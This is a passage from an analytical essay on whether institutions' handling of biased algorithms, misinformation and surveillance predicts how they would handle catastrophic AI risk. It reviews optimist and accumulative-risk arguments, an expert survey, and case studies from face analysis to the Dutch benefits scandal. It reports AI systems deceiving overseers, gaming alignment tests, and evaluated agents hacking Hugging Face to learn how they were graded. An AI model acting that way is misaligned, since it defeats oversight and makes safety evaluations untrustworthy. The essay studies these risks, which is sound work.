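A defender of the program can point out that a flag means the same in both groups, since 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend. A critic can answer that people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Both are right, and both ideas of fairness are reasonable. To reduce group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the program would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. As long as the base rates differ, no program can equalise the PPV,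 the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed unless it never flags anyone by mistake.

Part of the apparent failure on bias is therefore disagreement about the goal. A critic who chooses the measure of fairness afterwards can find bias in almost any imperfect program of this kind, even in a country with excellent regulators, so such findings are weak evidence about how institutions will handle catastrophic risk. But the theorem does not excuse every biased system. Nobody defended the hospital program's rankings as fair under some legitimate definition, and there is no need for a face-recognition system to make more errors on dark-skinned faces. Those failures are better evidence about institutions because people agreed on what the software should have done.

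People who agree that extinction should be avoided can also disagree about whether the danger is real, what risk is acceptable and who should have powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes one such conflict. Limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and makes other risks worse. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, and they expect experts to keep disagreeing. The opponents of an AI safety bill that California considered in 2024 included companies protecting their interests, but also scholars and advocates of progress who thought the government was overstepping its authority on the basis of a danger they did not accept.

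### Differences that make catastrophe harder

Engineers can fix a biased program by trial and error, but nobody can study repeated cases of humanity losing control of AI. Developers have to learn from smaller failures and hope that the large one would happen in the same way. A commenter on Shah's newsletter pointed out that testing hundreds of designs in a laboratory is fine only while the systems are not smart enough to break out or recognise the test. Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically, and developers to learn from those failures instead of hiding the symptoms.

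A lender can withdraw a biased program and compensate the people it rejected. Some current harms, such as years spent in prison, are permanent, but institutions survive them and can do better next time, which would not be possible after a lasting loss of control. Suppose developers release 100 powerful models, each with an independent 99% chance of causing no disaster. On average, one of them would cause a disaster, which would be an excellent record if the harm were reversible. But if any disaster is final, the chance of getting through all 100 releases is only 37%. So even a very good record on current harms would not show that institutions are reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

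A capable system may also hide its faults. Shah said in 2019 that he could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, though he mentioned one exception, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems until they have little say in it. He expected people to notice a system withholding information and investigate, so he would have been very surprised if the first case of deception were the fatal one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and say that defenders can examine a model's internals and use better AI to detect deception.

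These defences require measurements that people can trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. This weakens the core of Shah's argument, because the prospect of extinction motivates developers only if they believe in it, and a system that hides its faults removes the evidence that would convince them.

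### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic, but for a different reason. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations need time to build products and rearrange their work. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but their main concern is whether capable systems gain the power to cause a catastrophe. They would rather prevent that than rely on giving the systems the right goals.

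Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to perform reliably in many minor jobs like this before anyone let it make important decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation would not show it to be zero.

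They think that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the pollution of the information ecosystem are far more important than catastrophic risks. Their argument does not excuse neglecting current harms. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

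They still consider the past relevant. They list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Companies could do this because the harm fell on other people, and the races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. Self-driving cars followed a similar pattern. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which was a major reason it fell behind.

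Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is social media, where companies arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons why transport went better. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, while researchers still dispute the effects of social media. Governments have also had more than a century to develop standards for transport. These reasons suggest that institutions will handle some AI risks better than others. If an AI agent broke into a power grid, it would leave damage and records, so people may be able to trace the cause as they can with a car crash. A slow transfer of decisions to AI systems would have no single moment of failure, so the record on social media would be a better guide to how institutions would handle it.

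The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not of the risks. According to their reply, he argued that AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first, so its resemblance to earlier technologies today does not show what will happen later. Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded military AI from their essay and conceded that regulation could come too late if organisations adopted AI fast enough.

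In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they also acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they want security experts to find weaknesses in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help regardless of who the attacker is or which model the attacker uses.

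Resilience, however, depends on ordinary government. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to reach thousands of hospitals and small utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking", and they blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency requirements and audits. The record on current harms is more relevant to their own plan than to the alternative, because an emergency order to a few AI companies could bypass Congress, but funding every hospital's defences could not. If Congress could not pass rules for biased algorithms, that is some evidence that it would not fund resilience.

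Events in 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models before release, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

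The first of these admissions matters most here. They had expected market forces to give companies an adequate incentive in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps, but OpenAI did not use known methods that would have prevented the incident. This failure is better evidence about catastrophic risk than a biased hiring program, because it involves a frontier developer trying to control its own agents. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in methods of control.

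They also think the incidents support their main prediction, that danger will emerge gradually and visibly. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Shah had made much the same prediction in 2019. Companies did respond. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

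### Whether the danger becomes clear in time

Visible danger is useful only if institutions have time to act on it:

date the danger becomes clear + time needed to respond < date it becomes irreversible

A gradual takeoff does not guarantee this. Shah stressed that "gradual" need not mean slow in calendar time. If AI passed through ten visible stages of two months each on the way to an irreversible loss of control, and the danger became undeniable at the start of the fifth, twelve months would remain. A company could halt a training run in that time, but a legislature that takes three years to pass a law could not respond, even if its members were frightened.

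People may also fail to recognise a stage when they reach it, and a series of stages gives a warning only if the last harmless one looks alarming. In the discussion of the newsletter, a commenter imagined a laboratory spending $1 billion on an automated search for a better AI design and finding a system with human-level general intelligence, when no earlier system had come close. Shah asked why nobody would have tried a $10 million search first. The commenter agreed that smaller searches would probably come first, but didn't know whether even a $100 million search would produce something that looked almost as capable.

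The economist Robin Hanson, another of the four optimists in Rohin Shah's newsletter, raised the opposite problem of alarms that come too early. Hanson preferred to save most of the effort until the danger was clear. He worried that AI safety's thousands of fans would confidently predict doom, and that the public would learn to ignore such arguments when doom did not arrive. If he is right, people may later need more evidence to be convinced than they would have needed at the start, and waiting for that evidence would use up some of the time that a gradual takeoff provides.

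Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, was also among the four. At the time he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and said that evidence from more powerful systems was most likely to change his mind. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that by November 2026 Christiano saw a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is the chance that such a system exists, not that it does harm. But the optimists relied on people noticing and correcting problems, and a year is very little time to do that.

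Christiano also described how developers could see a clear danger and still be unable to respond. If China stole a company's most advanced system while AI was rapidly improving itself, the company could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models behaving dangerously. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

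## The view that unsolved current harms can themselves lead to catastrophe

Both sides so far treat the record on current harms as a sign of how well institutions work. On a third view, the harms also add to catastrophic risk, because false information and surveillance can weaken the public and the governments that will have to deal with a later danger. This differs from the argument about shared causes, in which something like competitive pressure produces both current harms and catastrophic risks.

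### Existential risk factors

In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a repressive regime that never ends. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond, though it may not be a catastrophe of that kind itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries involved to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons.

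Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this idea to AI that already existed or was close to deployment. One of their pathways starts with social media advertising and ends in a failed pandemic response. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, so companies train their recommendation systems to show whatever holds attention. Emotionally charged posts, especially angry ones, do this well. Users see more of them, along with more of what they already believe, and become more polarised. Polarised users spread more misinformation, and propagandists can exploit them. In its 2016 campaigns, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to assemble large groups of like-minded people, then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

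Polarised voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws that prepare for a pandemic. During one, quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if most people cooperate, and people who distrust the authorities may not. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories about vaccines that spread during Covid-19, and they think a good response to a deadlier disease would require far fewer of them.

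The same distrust that would hamper the response to a natural pandemic would also hamper the response to a pathogen that terrorists had designed with an AI model's help. It could also delay the response to an AI system that had escaped control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention the "liar's dividend", the ability to dismiss true evidence as a deepfake once convincing fakes are common. Shah expected people to act when the evidence of danger became clear, but a public used to fakes may need more evidence than it otherwise would.

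Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pathway through surveillance is shorter. If a repressive government used AI to watch everyone and made itself permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even without a pandemic or war. They also treat the failure to control surveillance as a sign of later failures, as well as a cause of catastrophe. They cite a finding by Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that even democracies with robust oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes, and they ask how such countries will deal with more powerful technology.

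They did not estimate the probability of any step, and they deliberately left out the ways AI could reduce existential risk. They tentatively judged that AI's effect on tension between states deserved the most attention, because it affected five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. Surveillance affected only one. Discrimination, the best-documented current harm, has no pathway of its own in the diagram.

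We can write the contribution of a risk factor to a single threat as follows:

added risk = P(threat) × [P(response fails, with the harm) − P(response fails, without it)] × P(catastrophe, if the response fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic, that misinformation raises the chance of a failed response from 40% to 50%, and that one failed response in five ends in mass death. Misinformation then adds 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.2 percentage points, to the chance of mass death. Only the 10-point increase in failed responses counts, because the other failures would have happened anyway. Misinformation could also hamper the response to other threats. If there were five threats like this one, it would add about one percentage point in all.

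### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how current harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over or kills everyone, the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

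Her main scenario, set in 2035, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. People can no longer tell deepfakes from real recordings, and propagandists tailor false stories to each person. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves and stop trusting the media and public institutions. Automated trading and deceptive financial products make markets unstable.

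Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments occupied with their own crises cannot coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, today's accumulated harms matter most after the attack, when they make recovery harder. A society with stable markets and trusted authorities might have treated the blackouts as a terrible disaster and repaired the grids. But much of the danger comes from new capabilities. The attack itself is a misuse of advanced AI, and the scenario also includes small laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling under rights infringement but doesn't give it a specific step in the collapse.

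People could also lose control over AI gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions that no longer need people slowly stop serving them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that this is hard to prevent at the source because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which is largely what people want. Most of the work would be to manage how society adopts AI and ensure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Governments would do much of that through ordinary labour and welfare policy.

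Slow harm is also harder to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that slow harms can build up through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. If so, the optimists cannot count on a moment when the danger becomes obvious and institutions start to act.

### What 272 experts estimated

The experts who chose their top concerns in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also estimated how likely particular risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

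The researchers used the Delphi method, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October they saw the spread of the group's ratings and the anonymous explanations, and could revise their ratings. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

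Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things that are hard to measure. Examples of the last kind were a global collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state and systemic oppression across the world. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
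|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Discrimination | over 5% | 5–10% |

AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to loss of control. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, could cause harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own actions. Governance failure means that regulation and oversight don't keep pace with AI.

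These numbers cover more than mass death. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that their examples may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The false information category covers only AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation campaigns are a separate risk.

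The averages also hide large disagreements. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm, and no chance of catastrophe. Another thought discriminatory AI was already causing deaths, citing the treatment of the Uyghurs in China. An average of 6% could mean that everyone thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that one expert in ten gives it a 60% chance and the rest give it none. The rows are also hard to compare because different people rated them. About 100 experts claimed knowledge of discrimination and 71 of false information. People who choose to study a risk may be unusually worried about it.

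Specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one of those tournaments counted only events with at least 800 million deaths.

The main limitation for the third view is that the researchers asked about each risk separately. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, they asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a particular risk. An expert who imagined misinformation ruining a pandemic response could have counted those deaths under false information, while another could have left them out. Adding the rows together would also count some catastrophes twice, because a governance failure might cause harm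 by allowing the release of a dangerous model. The study is therefore evidence that many specialists think familiar harms could become enormous within five years, but it did not test whether one harm leads to another.

The second column is also a poor guide to policy. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, so experts may have imagined very different measures, and nobody estimated what the measures would cost.

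### Objections to the pathways

A story with many steps can sound convincing even when it is unlikely. If five steps each have a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction by arguing that its complexity helps people see how failures spread between systems. That may help them find weak points, but it does not make the scenario more probable. She hopes that computer simulations will test her hypothesis. She sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive hypothesis, but that is not evidence that the two are equally likely.

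Misinformation could weaken a society's response to emergencies even if nothing like the 2035 scenario ever happens, so the general claim is easier to defend than any particular story. The size of the effect depends on how strongly false content changes what people believe and do, which researchers can measure.

Another objection is that societies have survived great strain before, and past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about the speed of the damage, but it is weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, because billions of people accepted a vaccine despite widespread misinformation, and economies recovered.

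*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment, which both describe harms feeding one another until they lead to catastrophe, with hardly any opposition from society. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. Their response could slow or reverse the decline, but it could also cause a crisis. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make even a sound bank fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists.

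Even if a current harm contributes to catastrophe, fixing it may not be the cheapest way to reduce the risk. In the pandemic example, suppose a government can spend the same money either on halving the effect of misinformation or on protective equipment that lowers the chance of a failed response from 50% to 30%. The first option reduces the risk of mass death by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.4. But if misinformation hampers the response to five such threats and the equipment helps with only one, the first option reduces the total risk by 0.5 points, which makes it the better choice. The case for working on a risk factor therefore depends on how many dangers it affects and on whether anyone knows how to reduce it that much. A government might still want to reduce misinformation or discrimination for the sake of the people they harm now.

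### What a cause adds to a forecast

Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance that institutions will fail to handle catastrophic AI risk. If she decides that the record on current harms is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), her estimate stays at 30%. But if she also believes that persistent misinformation will ruin 5% of the responses that would otherwise have succeeded, she should raise her estimate to 33.5%, because 5% of the remaining 70% is 3.5%. If her 30% already accounted for misinformation, this would count the same damage twice.

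A current harm can be strong evidence that institutions will fail to prevent an AI catastrophe but contribute little to causing one, or the reverse. If a country takes fifteen years to fix a biased welfare program, the delay is still evidence about its institutions after the repair, but the program is no longer doing any damage. Disputes over the fairness of a program that predicts reoffending are weak evidence about institutional competence, but they could still make people trust the courts less. Forecasters who treat harms as evidence need the history of how institutions responded, including the problems they solved, while those who treat harms as causes need to know how much damage remains and whether it will last until dangerous AI arrives.

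## The record on biased algorithms

Bias is a good test of the pessimists' premise that institutions have failed on current harms, because researchers can count a biased program's errors before and after a repair. The record is mixed. Two of three companies nearly closed the gaps in their face-analysis software within months of a critical audit. But the Dutch government expects to be paying victims of a biased benefits system until the end of 2027, nine years after journalists exposed it.

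### Public audits of face-analysis software

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label people in photographs as men or women. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well on them and still do badly on dark-skinned faces. The researchers built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

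*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that the gender classification programs it tested were right 88% to 94% of the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test portraits but at least 61% of each program's errors. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A company could have cited only the overall accuracy and presented its program as good enough for everyone. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality, but the same pattern appeared in the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones.

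The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap here is the difference between a program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best, in percentage points:

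| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The main obstacle had been noticing the problem. None of the three original companies had published its program's accuracy on the standard benchmarks, either overall or by group. Once outsiders had measured the problem, fixing it also improved the products, cutting error rates across the whole collection by about 6 to 8 percentage points. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicly naming the companies helped, but nobody tested those two in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start.

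Reported error rates also depend on who does the measuring. IBM reported that its new program misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women on IBM's own version of the test, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17%.

Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most of the face recognition programs it tested worked better for some groups than for others. False matches, in which the software mistakes two people for one, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Fixing one kind of face software therefore did not mean the industry had fixed the others.

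Buyers can now check for this problem. A March 2025 table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises how each algorithm's two main error rates vary by age, sex and race. Accuracy has also improved. In slides for a talk, Grother, of NIST, describes "broad durable gains" by one developer, Rank One Computing, from 2017 to 2026. Its software made fewer false rejections, in which it fails to recognise the same person, when set to allow one false match in a million comparisons.

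False matches, however, can lead police to accuse the wrong person, and searches of large databases produce many of them. If police search ten million photographs at that setting, they should expect about ten false matches. If the false-match rate is ten times higher for one group, a search of ten million photographs of people from that group would produce about a hundred. Better algorithms let police use a stricter setting without missing as many suspects, but police have to buy them and change the setting. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

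Police also have to check what the software suggests. After a false match, they held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance video showed that the suspect was not. An officer could have prevented her arrest by comparing her with the video, without better software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. The true number could be much higher, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many searches police ran.

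Regulators did act against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system led staff to confront innocent customers as shoplifters and to search an 11-year-old girl. The regulators noted more false matches in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Some vendors also gave up business voluntarily. During the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. By then the audit had been public for more than two years, and it had been enough to make companies improve a product but apparently not to make them turn away customers.

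### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias. Employers must publish the audit results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

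The audits compare how often a tool favours people of each sex and race. The law sets no limit on the difference, so the city does not have to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. An employer can comply by publishing bad figures. The law therefore relies on publicity to make companies want to improve, as *Gender Shades* did.

Few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. These rates, both below 5%, don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that its tool doesn't count because a recruiter makes the final decision.

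The city agency was in a better position to find out, but it rarely did. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA.

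If all 17 were real, the agency caught about 6% of the violations in the cases it reviewed. At that rate, even if the agency reviewed every employer, a fine would deter a purely self-interested one only if it were about 17 times what the employer saves by ignoring the law. Complaints could not make up for the weak reviews. In a statement reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the comptroller pointed out that applicants often do not know an AI tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

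Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They wrote for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. If the agency keeps its promise, the city will begin looking properly for violations about three years after enforcement started.

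### Colorado's law, from 2024 to 2026

Colorado's legislature went further with its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It required the companies behind these systems to assess the systems' effects and take steps to prevent discrimination, as well as disclose information.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. It keeps rules on transparency and documentation, and rights for consumers when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them.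 According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. The Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, and the European Union had agreed that month to delay parts of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee of Colorado legislators recommended the new approach. Even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

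Optimists can say that the legislature corrected its own unworkable law before it did any damage, while pessimists can say that it gave in to pressure. The law's history cannot settle this, because the law never operated and so nobody learned what the assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented. But it does show that an agreement can fall apart between the signing of a law and the date when companies must obey it. The original gap was 21 months, which gave opponents plenty of time to organise. Laws on catastrophic risk face the same danger if they also give companies a long time to prepare.

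### A lawsuit under older laws

American law bars employers from discriminating, whatever tools they use, so victims can sue without a new law. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, alleging that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, joined him. They said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had almost always rejected them without an interview.

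Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether these laws could apply to it. Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) that the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The judge accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because employers had plausibly handed it their usual job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

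In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim together, a decision that requires only a low standard of proof at that stage. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent much larger groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday responded in November that these groups could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argued that two different companies had built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses which to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The hearing on class status is set for March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools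 Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

After more than three years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the rejections alone cannot show that it does. If each application has an independent 2% chance of leading to an interview, about 13% of people who apply for 100 jobs will get no interviews, even if nobody discriminates. To establish bias, someone would have to compare how the software treats similar applicants of different ages or races, using records that belong to Workday and its customers. The lawsuit is partly an attempt to get the kind of measurement that Buolamwini and Gebru could make themselves. The case is a fair example of how slowly courts determine whether software is biased, but it should not be counted as a proven example of bias.

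### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they contained errors. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the model counted dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concluded that racial profiling was part of the model's design.

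Officials used the algorithm's scores to help decide whom to investigate, but officials and legislators had made the penalties severe. Without those penalties, a high score might have led to nothing worse than an unfair inspection. When officials suspected fraud, they immediately stopped the family's benefit and demanded repayment of everything the family had received, with almost no way to appeal. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a family could owe tens of thousands of euros because of a minor mistake. The approach lasted until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, ruled against it.

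Journalists at the broadcaster RTL exposed the scandal in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The government then had a strong motive to make amends, broad agreement that it should, and plenty of money. By October 2021 it had set aside a €5 billion fund, including €1.3 billion for children, former partners and people mistreated over other benefits (NL Times, *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation*, 2021). About 95,000 children were to receive between €2,000 and €10,000 each.

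The Dutch government paid compensation slowly. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Officials had given 95% of them an initial light check and recognised 33,335 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The government also took over €887 million of parents' debts. Many parents with larger losses waited years for a full settlement, and the government now aims to compensate all of them by the end of 2027.

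The finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC reported in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, those payments total at least €600 million. Paying quickly after a light check was defensible when real victims were in debt. But the government had trouble establishing what had happened to a particular family, both when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and when it later compensated thousands of others by mistake.

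This is close to what Yudkowsky's law of continued failure predicts. A system failed massively, and it remained bad at a related task even after the failure had brought down a government. In February 2024, a parliamentary inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they treated people's constitutional rights (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). That November, Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) described another discriminatory government algorithm, at the agency that handles student grants.

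### Which steps failed

Judged by the four steps of institutional capacity, the cases look quite different from one another:

| Case | Noticing | Wanting to act | Agreeing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis software | Outside researchers did it | Yes, after publicity | Not needed | Fast, though IBM lagged |
| New York hiring law | Poor | Yes, in 2021 | Yes | Poor |
| Colorado law | Untested | Weakened | Reversed | Untested |
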